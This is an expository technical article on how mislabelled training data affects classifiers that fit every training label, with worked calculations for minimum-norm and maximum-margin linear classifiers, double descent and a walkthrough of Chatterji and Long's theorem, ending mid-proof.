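# How much damage wrong training labels can do to classifiers that fit their training data exactly

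## Classifiers that fit every training label, and the ways labels go wrong

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as X-rays into healthy and diseased. A training procedure picks the rule using a set of examples, each consisting of an input and a label that records its class. Some labels are usually wrong, because annotators make mistakes, records get mixed up or somebody tampers with the data. The classical remedy was to use a rule too simple to fit every label. Many current models are much more flexible. They are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and training often runs until the model gives every training example its recorded label, right or wrong. Such a model is called an interpolating classifier. It has learned the wrong class for every mislabelled example, but its error on new examples may hardly change.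 The size of the change depends on how many labels are wrong, which ones they are, and the geometry of the data.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard neural networks on them. An Inception network fitted all the random labels and then got 9.78% of the test images right, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training label and got 85.75% of the test images right, even without data augmentation and weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted them all, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation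 and Occam's razor*, explain why this posed a problem for classical learning theory. The theory guarantees similar error on training and test data when the class of available rules is restricted enough, but a network that can fit random labels does not draw on such a class. Researchers have since studied interpolation without much harm ("benign overfitting" or "benign interpolation") in simpler models too, of which linear classifiers are the simplest.

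### Linear classifiers that interpolate

A linear classifier has one weight for each of the p coordinates of its input. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the products to get a score w·x, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The signed distance of an input x with recorded label y from the boundary between the two predictions is y(w·x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This distance is negative when the prediction differs from the recorded label. The margin of the classifier is the smallest of these distances over the training set.

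Finding p weights that give n training examples scores equal to their labels means solving n linear equations in p unknowns. If p is larger than n and no input is a linear combination of the others, the equations have infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are. With a hundred such examples in 10,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so zero training error is no evidence that the labels are right. The damage from wrong labels depends on which classifier the training procedure picks, and two choices matter most. The minimum-norm classifier is the shortest weight vector w whose score on each training example equals the label, +1 or −1. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives each training example a score with the same sign as its label and an absolute value of at least 1. Since the smallest absolute score is then exactly 1,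 the margin is 1/‖w‖, and the shortest vector has the widest margin.

Two examples in three dimensions are enough to see both at work. Let the inputs be x₁ = (1, 2, 0) and x₂ = (1, 0, 2), and suppose that the sign of the first coordinate determines the true class, so that both belong to +1. The second and third coordinates are noise. The minimum-norm classifier is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, here w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, so only the dot products between inputs enter the calculation. Each input has a dot product of 5 with itself and 1 with the other, which gives

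5α₁ + α₂ = 1 and α₁ + 5α₂ = 1.

Both coefficients are 1/6, which gives w = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with length 0.58. The true rule, (1, 0, 0), also has zero training error, but its length is 1. The classifier (−5/3, 4/3, 4/3), with length 2.5, has zero training error too, even though its first coordinate has the wrong sign.

If the second label is wrongly recorded as −1, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes −1, the coefficients become 1/4 and −1/4, and w = (0, 1/2, −1/2). The weight is now entirely on the coordinates that differ between the two examples, and the first coordinate has no influence. Nothing better was possible, because one of the two labels is wrong. The margin shrinks from 1.73 to 1.41.

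In both versions the maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers are the same vector, but they can differ. If we restore the correct label and move the second input to (6, 0, 2), the vector (0.2, 0.4, 0) scores 1 on the first example and 1.2 on the second, which satisfies the maximum-margin condition. The minimum-norm classifier must score exactly 1 on both, which requires a longer vector. The two classifiers coincide when every example is a support vector, meaning that it scores exactly 1 and helps determine the boundary. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, cite a result of Muthukumar and colleagues that enough overparameterisation makes every example a support vector when all inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution.

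Short weight vectors do not guarantee good prediction. Zhang and colleagues solved a version of the same equations for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with no safeguard against overfitting. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error, even though the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390.

### Why training ends at these two classifiers

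Gradient descent, the standard way of training, can produce a short weight vector without an explicit requirement for one. It moves the weights in small steps that lower a loss, a measure of how badly the scores match the labels. If the loss is the squared difference between score and label, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the inputs, and the only such sum that fits all the labels is the minimum-norm solution.

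Classification more often uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), which shrinks as the score grows on the correct side but never reaches zero. If the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector puts every training example on the side of its label, the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with small enough steps, this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier from any starting point. After t steps, the weights are the maximum-margin vector times log t, plus a remainder that grows far more slowly.

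This happens because, once the scores are large, each example's influence on the weights is roughly exp(−y(w·x)), so the examples with the smallest scores account for nearly all of the change in the weights. The weight vector becomes a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution. Wrong labels are a concern for the same reason. A mislabelled example is hard to fit, so its score lags behind the others, and it might come to dominate the updates late in training. Chatterji and Long identify this risk and show that high dimension can limit it.

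The theorem has limits when applied to a classifier from an actual training run. For almost every dataset, the distance to the maximum-margin direction after t training steps shrinks only like 1/log t, so squaring the number of steps halves it, while the loss falls like 1/t. Training that stops at a tiny loss may therefore stop some way short of that direction. Soudry and colleagues also leave out the intercept, a constant added to the score, and they point out that other training methods, such as the widely used Adam, favor different solutions.

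### The two-cluster model

To say how much a wrong label costs, one needs an assumption about where the data come from. Chatterji and Long use a model with two overlapping clouds of points. A fair coin decides the true label ỹ, which is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = ỹμ + q,

where μ is a fixed vector and q is random noise with mean zero and about unit size in each coordinate. One class thus centres on μ and the other on −μ. The length ‖μ‖ is the signal strength. The noise need not be Gaussian in their analysis, but the arithmetic is easiest if each coordinate of q is an independent standard normal variable.

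In that case the error of any linear classifier has a simple formula. On a new example, the score times the true label has mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the probability of a wrong prediction is

Φ(−w·μ/‖w‖),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A wrong training label can therefore do harm in two ways only: it can lower w·μ, the part of the weights that lies along the signal, or it can lengthen w without adding to that part. In the two-point example, with μ = (1, 0, 0), the flipped label brought w·μ down to zero, and an error of one third or less turned into... exactly one half.

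 The formula puts the figure before the flip at 28%.

With n = 100 training examples in p = 10,000 dimensions and ‖μ‖² = 30, the best possible weights point along μ and misclassify about two cases in a hundred million. Weights that are 60 degrees off still misclassify only three in a thousand, so the weights can be damaged considerably before anyone would notice. Chatterji and Long compare this to a vote. If 100 experts are each right three times out of four, independently, the majority is still more than 95% accurate after 25 of their votes are reversed.

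With the same numbers, an interpolating classifier can fit a wrong label because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two are almost at right angles. The squared length of an input is about 10,000, nearly all of it from noise, while the dot product of two different inputs is around 100 in size from the noise, plus or minus 30 from the signal. Each example therefore has a direction almost to itself, and the weights can fit its label along that direction. One of Chatterji and Long's simulations used yes-or-no attributes instead of Gaussian ones, with 100 training examples and 5% of labels flipped at random. The maximum-margin classifier fitted every recorded label in every run.

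### Specifying the corruption

"Five per cent of the labels are wrong" can describe very different situations. The mildest is random classification noise, which *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced with the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. A search sometimes misses contraband, or finds somebody else's contraband on an honest traveller. Each label is reversed independently with the same probability η, and the inputs are unchanged. This probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information. With n = 100 and η = 0.05, the number of wrong labels, m, averages five but can easily be anything from one to nine. Angluin and Laird proposed choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels, since a limited set of rules might contain none that agrees with all of them. An overparameterised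 classifier always has a rule available that agrees with every label, and training selects such a rule.

Real mistakes tend to cluster on difficult inputs. Massart noise allows for this by letting the flip probability η(x) vary between inputs, up to a maximum of η. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gives an equivalent description in which an adversary controls each label with probability η and the label is otherwise correct. The labels are at least as clean as under random flips at rate η, but *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the uneven noise causes trouble for algorithms that rely on uniform noise. The paper gives an algorithm that needs about as many examples under Massart noise as the best known methods need under random flips. Because this algorithm is designed for noisy labels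 and is not designed to fit every one, the result does not carry over to interpolating classifiers.

Adversarial label noise limits the overall rate of wrong labels but not the rate at any individual input. In Chatterji and Long's version, the adversary may change labels anywhere in the population, as long as the distribution of inputs stays the same and the probability of drawing an example with a changed label is at most η. The wrong labels can therefore be concentrated in one region, where they may reinforce each other.

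This adversary commits to a plan before the sample is drawn. A stronger adversary sees the n training examples first, then flips up to m labels of its choice.

| Corruption | What determines the wrong labels | What can happen to a type of input that makes up 5% of the population, with η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | An independent coin toss per example | About 1 in 20 of its labels is wrong |
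| Massart noise | A coin toss whose odds an adversary can lower | On average at most 1 in 20 is wrong |
| Adversarial label noise | An adversary who has not seen the sample | All of its labels are wrong |
| Flips after seeing the sample | An adversary who knows all n examples | The adversary can spend its flips here or on whichever examples do most harm |

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that in one sense an adversary gains little by seeing the sample before corrupting it. Any method that withstands an adversary who commits in advance can also withstand one who looks first, if it collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it. However, their bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so for 100 examples it is a hundred million before constants. The theorem doesn't cover someone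 who trains on all 100 examples and fits every label, and in that case it can matter whether the adversary sees the sample first.

Some adversaries can do more than reverse labels. In the malicious noise model that Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary replaces randomly selected examples, including their inputs. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes nasty noise, in which the adversary also chooses which examples to replace. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide class of problems, no method can reach an error of ε if the rate of malicious noise is ε or higher. By contrast, any rate of random label flips below one half is tolerable with enough examples, so results about replaced inputs are a poor guide to reversed labels.

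*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes attacks meant to raise the average error over new examples from attacks on the prediction for one input that the adversary knows in advance. Flipping a few labels may be enough to reverse one prediction even if it barely changes the average error.

### Errors against true labels and against recorded ones

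If the training labels contain mistakes, the test labels often do too, and a test error then mixes the mistakes of the classifier with those of the labels. The clean-label error is the probability of a wrong prediction on a new example, judged by its true label. Write d for it. Under random flips, a prediction disagrees with the recorded test label either because the prediction is wrong and the label right, or because the prediction is right and the label wrong. Angluin and Laird add up the two cases:

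d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

A classifier with a clean-label error of 1% thus has an error of 5.9% on test labels of which 5% are wrong, and even a perfect one has an error of 5%. An interpolating classifier has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its error on noisy test labels is at least η however much data it gets, even if the wrong training labels do no damage. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this to explain why the classical bounds on that gap are uninformative here.

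Error on noisy test labels cannot fall below η when labels are flipped at random, but it can under other kinds of noise. Under Massart noise, the lowest attainable error on noisy labels is the average of η(x), which *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) observes can be far below η. If an adversary reverses every label in one region, there is no lower limit, because a classifier that copies those reversals will match every noisy test label there and get every true label wrong. Its error can then be very low on noisy labels but as high as η on clean ones. Chatterji and Long's main bound is for noisy test labels and includes η as a term. They remark that the same bound holds for clean labels without that term.

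## Calculating what one wrong label does to a minimum-norm classifier

The minimum-norm classifier has an explicit formula, so algebra is enough to find the effect of a wrong label. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y be the list of recorded labels. The classifier is the shortest w that satisfies Xw = y. It is a weighted sum of the inputs, w = Xᵀα, because any part of w at right angles to all of them would add length without changing a training score. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀα = y, and therefore

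w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

XXᵀ is the Gram matrix, the n-by-n table of dot products between training inputs. It has an inverse as long as no input is a linear combination of the others. Since w is linear in y, flipping a given label changes w by a vector of the same length whether the other labels are right or wrong.

### The effect of one flip

Flipping label i turns yᵢ into −yᵢ, which subtracts 2yᵢ from one entry of y. The weights change by −2yᵢvᵢ, where

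vᵢ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹eᵢ

and eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In the dot product of vᵢ with itself, XXᵀ cancels one of the two inverses, and what remains is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse Gram matrix. The squared length of the change in w is therefore

4[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This entry has a geometric meaning. Multiplying vᵢ by X gives eᵢ, so vᵢ scores 1 on example i and 0 on every other training example, which puts it at right angles to all the other inputs. It is also a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it must point along the part of xᵢ that the other inputs cannot reproduce. Let hᵢ be the length of that part. It is the distance from xᵢ to the span of the other inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. To score 1 on xᵢ, a vector in this direction needs length 1/hᵢ, so

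[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ = 1/hᵢ²,

and the flip moves w by a distance of 2/hᵢ. In other words, the classifier fits a wrong label by means of whatever is unique to that input. If a lot is unique to it, a small change in the weights is enough. If the input is almost a combination of the others, the weights have to change a great deal.

The two-point example confirms this. The second input has squared length 5, and its component along the first input has squared length 1/5, so h² is 4.8 and the squared change should be 4/4.8, or 5/6. The weight vectors before and after the flip were (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, −1/2), and their difference has squared length 5/6.

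For larger problems, the size of hᵢ depends on how many dimensions the other inputs leave free. Suppose the inputs are pure noise, with independent standard normal coordinates. The other n − 1 inputs span n − 1 dimensions, which leaves p − n + 1 dimensions at right angles to them, and hᵢ² is a sum of that many squared standard normal variables. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) uses the equivalent fact that the reciprocal of each diagonal entry of the inverse Gram matrix has a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The entry itself therefore has a mean of 1/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2, and an infinite mean when p is n or n + 1.

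With n = 100, this gives the following values, where "typical" means the square root of the average square.

| Dimensions p | Average h² | Typical change in w from one flip | Typical length of w | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 20% |
| 200 | 101 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 20% |

The same flip thus moves the weights 33 times as far in 110 dimensions as in 10,000.

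### The peak near p = n

This growth near p = n is behind a pattern known as double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error first falls, then climbs to a peak around the point where the model can just fit all the training labels, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues calculated the curve exactly for regression, in which the labels are numbers. Their labels are a linear function of D Gaussian features plus noise of variance σ², and the minimum-norm solution uses only p of the features. When p is at least n + 2, the noise in the labels adds

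σ²n/(p − n − 1)

to the expected squared error of the predictions. This is σ² times the sum of the n average diagonal entries. A flipped label is a label error of size 2, and if the choice of labels to flip has nothing to do with the inputs, m flips in pure noise change w by a vector with an average squared length of 4m/(p − n − 1).

One of their illustrations has 40 examples, 100 features, true weights of length 1 and σ² = 1/25. The model uses a random selection of p features, and the ones it leaves out act as extra noise in the labels. According to the formula, the expected squared error is 1.04 with no features and 25.7 with 38. It is infinite from 39 to 41, then falls to 25.4 with 42 and 0.67 with all 100.

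The infinite average comes from rare training sets. At p = n, only one dimension is left for h, and h² is above 0.45 about half the time, so the median flip moves w by a distance of about 3. Occasionally, though, an input lies almost exactly in the span of the others, and the change is very large. A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%, but it can still peak. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), experimenters found double descent in classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression long before the term existed. Some kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of examples, and the error rose as n approached p, so more data can make such a classifier worse.

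The result does not require Gaussian inputs. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) let n and p grow with a fixed ratio γ = p/n above 1. They require only independent coordinates with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four. The noise then contributes σ²/(γ − 1), the same as for Gaussian inputs in large samples. They attribute the fall beyond the peak to the length of the solution, which shrinks because the classifier can spread the same fit over more coordinates.

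But as p grows, the minimum-norm solution also captures less of any fixed true direction, because it always lies in the span of the n inputs, and this span makes up a smaller and smaller part of the whole space. In the simplest setting of Hastie and colleagues, the error ends up close to that of a model that always predicts zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

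### Why the change should be compared with the signal

The last column of the table is the same in every row. In pure noise, the squared length of w averages n/(p − n − 1), so the change from one flip is always about 2/√n times the length of w. A classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, and relative to the length of w, a flip is just as disruptive in 10,000 dimensions as in 110.

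The error, however, depends on w·μ/‖w‖, so a large turn of the weights does little harm if it happens at right angles to μ. To find out how much of the turn affects the signal, one has to put the class means back into the Gram matrix. In the two-cluster model, xᵢ = ỹᵢμ + qᵢ, and the dot product of two inputs is

xᵢ·xⱼ = ỹᵢỹⱼ‖μ‖² + ỹᵢ(μ·qⱼ) + ỹⱼ(μ·qᵢ) + qᵢ·qⱼ.

If p is much larger than n, the last term is close to p when i = j and relatively small otherwise. The two middle terms average out to zero. Keeping only the largest parts gives

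XXᵀ ≈ pI + ‖μ‖²ỹỹᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and ỹ is the list of true labels. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, split the matrix in the same way but keep every term, and so arrive at rigorous bounds of the same form as the approximation below. That approximation is a leading-order calculation worked out for this example, with no theorem to guarantee its exact figures.

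The approximate matrix is easy to invert. With r = n‖μ‖²/p,

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ ≈ (1/p)[I − (r/(n(1 + r)))ỹỹᵀ].

Multiplying this by pI + ‖μ‖²ỹỹᵀ gives the identity. Here r is the ratio of the signal that all n examples share to the noise in a single example. In the standard example, with n = 100, p = 10,000 and ‖μ‖² = 30, r is 0.3.

### The error after m flips

Suppose now that m of the n recorded labels are wrong, and let η = m/n. The recorded and true labels agree in n − m places and disagree in m, so ỹ·y = n − 2m = n(1 − 2η). This number is all that the calculation needs to know about the flips. The squared length of the weights is yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which comes to

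‖w‖² ≈ (n/p)(1 + 4η(1 − η)r)/(1 + r).

For the signal part, w·μ = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xμ. The entries of Xμ are the dot products of the inputs with μ, and without the noise they are simply ‖μ‖² times the true labels. This gives

w·μ ≈ r(1 − 2η)/(1 + r).

Dividing the first result by the square of the second gives

(‖w‖/w·μ)² ≈ (n/p)(1 + r)(1 + 4η(1 − η)r)/(r²(1 − 2η)²).

The clean-label error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the inverse square root of this expression. The results for the standard example follow.

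| Wrong labels out of 100 | w·μ | ‖w‖ | w·μ/‖w‖ | Clean-label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.231 | 0.0877 | 2.63 | 0.43% |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.0882 | 2.56 | 0.52% |
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.0902 | 2.30 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.185 | 0.0923 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.138 | 0.0958 | 1.45 | 7.4% |

The first wrong label adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, and even with a fifth of the labels wrong, the classifier is right more than 90% of the time. Most of the damage comes from the loss of signal, since 20 flips reduce w·μ by 40% but lengthen w by only 9%. The error also rises faster as flips accumulate, because the normal density increases towards the mean. If labels are flipped at random at a rate of 5%, there are usually between one and nine wrong labels, which give an error between 0.5% and 2.0%.

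The first flip changes the weights a lot but does little harm. It moves w by 0.020, which is 23% of w's length, and turns it by 13 degrees. But the angle between w and μ grows only from 61.3 to 62.1 degrees. The turn is almost entirely towards the noise of the mislabelled example, and new examples have very little component in that direction.

Each training score is the sum of a signal term and a noise term, w·xᵢ = ỹᵢ(w·μ) + w·qᵢ. With ten wrong labels, the signal gives every example a score of about 0.185 in the direction of its true class. A correctly labelled example needs a total of 1 in that direction, so its noise has to supply the remaining 0.815. A mislabelled example needs a total of 1 in the opposite direction, so its noise has to supply 1.185. The coefficients αᵢ are in the same proportion, so a wrong label has about 45% more weight in the classifier than a right one. It does not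 dominate, because w must give every example a score of exactly 1 in size.

The length of the change in w is a poor measure of the damage, even when p is far above n. If p rises to 40,000 and the signal stays at ‖μ‖² = 30, one flip moves the weights only half as far as in 10,000 dimensions but raises the error by almost five times as much, 0.44 percentage points, from 7.4% to 7.8%. The signal part of w is then so small that a shorter change does more harm.

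### What the approximation leaves out

At this order of approximation, only the number of wrong labels matters, not which ones are wrong, because the approximate Gram matrix treats all examples as equally long, equally far from one another and equally typical of their class. For real examples, the dot product of an input with μ, counted in the direction of its true class, averages 30 but varies by about 5.5 from one example to the next, and the signal lost to a flip varies nearly in proportion. Flipping an example that lies unusually far along its own class mean therefore does more damage than the table shows. The approximation also ignores overlaps between the noise of different examples. Each overlap is small, but an adversary could look for a set of examples whose overlaps add up.

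If nobody chooses which labels to flip, the neglected terms matter little in the standard example. They can be restored using the exact inverse that Hashimoto and colleagues derive. Including the terms at their average values raises the error without any flips from 0.43% to 0.44%. That error varies between training sets by about 0.05 percentage points, roughly half the effect of a single flip.

The approximation fails when p is close to n because it replaces the noise part of the Gram matrix with p times the identity. At p = 200 and n = 100, the average diagonal entry of the inverse for pure noise is 1/99, about twice the 1/200 the approximation gives. The formula for m flips therefore does not reproduce the peak.

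The percentages also depend on the noise being Gaussian. If we know only that the noise coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, a lemma in Hashimoto and colleagues' paper still shows that the clean-label error is at most half of (‖w‖/(w·μ))². With no flipped labels, that limit is 7.2%, far above the 0.43% for Gaussian noise. For heavy-tailed noise, the formula therefore predicts the ratio w·μ/‖w‖ better than it predicts the error.

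### Removing an example instead of flipping its label

Learning theorists have studied a closely related change, removing one example from the training set. A method has good leave-one-out stability if, on average, omitting an example from training does not raise the loss on that example much. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) examine this property for minimum-norm solutions in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*. They also cover kernel machines, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs and have a solution of the same form.

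Removing an example moves the weights along the same line as flipping its label. Let w₋ᵢ be the minimum-norm classifier for the other n − 1 examples. The difference between w and w₋ᵢ scores 0 on all of them, so it must be a multiple of vᵢ, and its size is whatever w₋ᵢ lacks on example i:

w = w₋ᵢ + (yᵢ − w₋ᵢ·xᵢ)vᵢ.

Rangamani and colleagues find the matching identity for the inverse Gram matrix, in which the same diagonal entry, [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, appears as a divisor.

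In the standard example, a classifier trained without example i gives it a score of about 0.23 towards its true class. Adding the example with the right label raises that score by 0.77, to 1, while adding it with the wrong label lowers it by 1.23, to −1. Flipping the label therefore changes the score by 2 in total. Deleting a wrongly labelled example, instead of correcting its label, moves the weights about 61% of the way to where the correction would have put them.

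The main theorem of Rangamani and colleagues gives an upper limit on the leave-one-out instability of any interpolating solution of the least-squares problem, and this limit is lowest for the minimum-norm one. For linear models, it rests on a bound for the change in w when one example is missing:

‖w − w₋ᵢ‖ ≤ ‖y‖/s,

where s is the smallest singular value of X, which is close to zero when some combination of the inputs almost cancels out. In random data this happens near p = n, so the bound has the same peak as the exact formula.

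Away from the peak, the bound is too loose to estimate the effect of one wrong label. In the standard example, s is about 90 and ‖y‖ is 10, so the bound is 0.11, which is more than the length of the whole weight vector (0.088). The true change is about 0.008. Rangamani and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful analysis might give tighter results. Their theorem is useful for comparing interpolating solutions and for showing the link to numerical stability.

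They also conclude that the minimum-norm solution has the lowest test error of all interpolating solutions. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the solution with the lowest bound need not have the lowest error. In their simulation, with 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions, test error rose steadily as they moved away from the minimum-norm solution in random directions. But the labels contained no noise, so the true weights also fitted all the training data and would have had zero test error. The simulation supports only the weaker claim that random departures from the minimum-norm solution increase test error.

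These results are also hard to apply to classifiers because they concern squared loss. An interpolating solution has zero loss on its training examples, so its leave-one-out instability is the average squared error on an example omitted from training. In the standard example with clean labels, this error is about 0.60, which is only moderately better than the error of 1 from a model that gives every input a score of 0. Yet the classifier gets 99.6% of new examples right, because its scores nearly always have the correct sign even though they are far too small.

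Flipping a label changes an example rather than removing it. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) relates the two. Changing an example is the same as removing it and adding back a different version, so instability under changes is at most twice the instability under removals. This assumes that the new version is no harder to fit than typical data. A wrong label is harder to fit, and in the standard example, flipping a label moves the weights 2.6 times as far as removing a correctly labelled example does.

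All of these calculations rely on the weights being linear in the labels. In a deep network, two minimum-norm solutions for almost identical training sets can have entirely different parameters. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the networks' outputs instead of their weights. They prove that replacing one training example has little effect on the output if some early part of the network is already stable and the next layer is close to rank one, meaning it passes on little more than a single direction. A stable early part is not enough without such a layer, and they construct a case in which replacing one example changes the output by an amount that does not shrink as the training set grows.

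## Bounding the influence of wrong labels on a maximum-margin classifier

The maximum-margin classifier has no general formula, so the algebra for the minimum-norm classifier does not carry over directly. Chatterji and Long instead follow gradient descent on its way to the maximum-margin direction and bound what the mislabelled examples can contribute at each step. They use the exponential loss, exp(−y(w·x)), which leads to the same direction as the logistic loss and makes the proofs simpler. Let zₖ = yₖxₖ be the k-th input multiplied by its recorded label, and let ℓₖ = exp(−w·zₖ) be the current loss on that example. A step of size a adds

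a(ℓ₁z₁ + … + ℓₙzₙ)

to the weights. Each example thus pulls w in the direction that improves its own score, with a strength proportional to its loss.

With few coordinates, mislabelled examples can gain an outsized influence this way. Suppose that each input had a single coordinate, equal to the true label, and that 10 of 100 labels were wrong. As the single weight grows, the loss falls on the correctly labelled examples and rises on the others. Training converges to a weight of log 3, about 1.1, where the 90 correctly labelled examples have a loss of 1/3 each and the 10 mislabelled ones a loss of 3 each. The gradients from the two groups then cancel, and each wrong label has nine times the influence of a right one. The weight still has the correct sign here, but with a few more coordinates such an imbalance can do real harm.

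In high dimensions, a classifier can use coordinates unrelated to the class to fit the wrong labels. Chatterji and Long compare these coordinates to slack variables, which older methods add to the optimisation so that individual examples can violate the margin. Once the classifier fits a mislabelled example well, that example's loss is small and it has little further effect on training.

### The theorem and its assumptions

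The theorem covers the two-cluster model, x = ỹμ + q, with fairly general noise q. The noise can have independent, mean-zero coordinates that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as for a normal variable or rarer. The coordinates' sub-Gaussian norm, a measure of spread, is at most 1, which fixes the scale. q can also be any rotation of such noise. The average squared length of q must be at least κp for some constant κ between 0 and 1, which prevents the noise from being confined to a few dimensions.

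The wrong labels may be flipped at random or chosen by an adversary who has not seen the sample. Their rate η must be at most 1/C, where C is a large constant that depends only on κ. C also appears in the other assumptions, as does δ, the probability of an unlucky training set.

| Assumption | Purpose in the proof |
|---|---|
| δ < 1/C | Restricts the theorem to small failure probabilities |
| n ≥ C log(1/δ) | Keeps the share of wrong labels in the sample from rising far above η |
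| p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² | Keeps the signal that all examples share small compared with the noise in each |
| p ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) | Keeps chance overlaps between the noise of different examples small, even added up over all n |
| ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) | Puts every training input clearly on the side of its true class |

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training data are separable and the maximum-margin classifier has an error on recorded labels of at most

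η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p),

where c > 0 also depends only on κ. The clean-label error is at most the second term, which does not contain η. As long as the rate of wrong labels stays below 1/C, the bound is therefore the same for clean and corrupted training data. Any difference between them is hidden in c.

The third assumption limits the strength of the signal by requiring r = n‖μ‖²/p to be at most 1/C. Although a stronger signal should help, the proof needs this limit because it relies on the inputs having little in common, and the signal is what they share. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the assumptions as rather strong, and later work has relaxed them.

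### Why no example comes to dominate

The proof first shows that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. With high probability, for some constant c₁, every input has squared length between p/c₁ and c₁p, and the dot product of any two inputs is at most c₁(‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ))) in absolute value.

To see why this helps, suppose that the inputs were exactly at right angles and all had squared length p. A training step would then raise the score of example k by apℓₖ, regardless of the other examples. Since w starts at zero, every example starts with a loss of 1, so all the losses would fall at the same rate and stay equal, whether the labels were right or wrong. If the squared lengths differed, the scores of longer inputs would rise faster, but the ratio between two losses would settle at the inverse ratio of the squared lengths, which is at most c₁².

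Real inputs overlap slightly, and the central lemma of Chatterji and Long shows that this does not change the picture much. At every step of training, the largest loss is at most 4c₁² times the smallest. The proof is by induction. Take two examples whose losses have the ratio A, let ℓ be the loss in the denominator, and let L be the sum of all n losses. One training step multiplies A by at most

exp(−(apℓ/c₁)(A − c₁²)) · exp(2ac₁(‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ)))L).

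The first factor comes from the effect of each of the two examples on its own score. If A is above c₁², this factor is below 1, because the example with the larger loss also receives the larger correction. The second factor is the largest effect that overlaps with other examples can have.

If A is at most 2c₁², a small enough step size ensures that a single step raises it by no more than about 13%, so it stays below 4c₁². If A is above 2c₁², the correction has to outweigh the overlaps. No loss exceeds 4c₁²ℓ at this point, by the induction hypothesis, and L is therefore at most 4c₁²nℓ. Putting this into the formula shows that the ratio cannot rise as long as

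p ≥ 8c₁²n(‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ))).

Both lower limits on the dimension p come from this inequality. The first term in the brackets requires p to exceed a multiple of n‖μ‖². The second requires √p to exceed a multiple of n√log(n/δ), so p must exceed a multiple of n² log(n/δ). Chatterji and Long suspect that the n² can be improved and identify this lemma as the bottleneck.

### From equal losses to a low error

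If no example's loss is much larger than another's, a small share of wrong labels contributes only a small share of the total loss L. That share is at most c₂(η + c′), where η is the label noise rate, c₂ = 4c₁² bounds the ratio between any two examples' losses, and c′ is a small allowance for a sample with more wrong labels than expected. For small η, wrong labels contribute at most one eighth of L.

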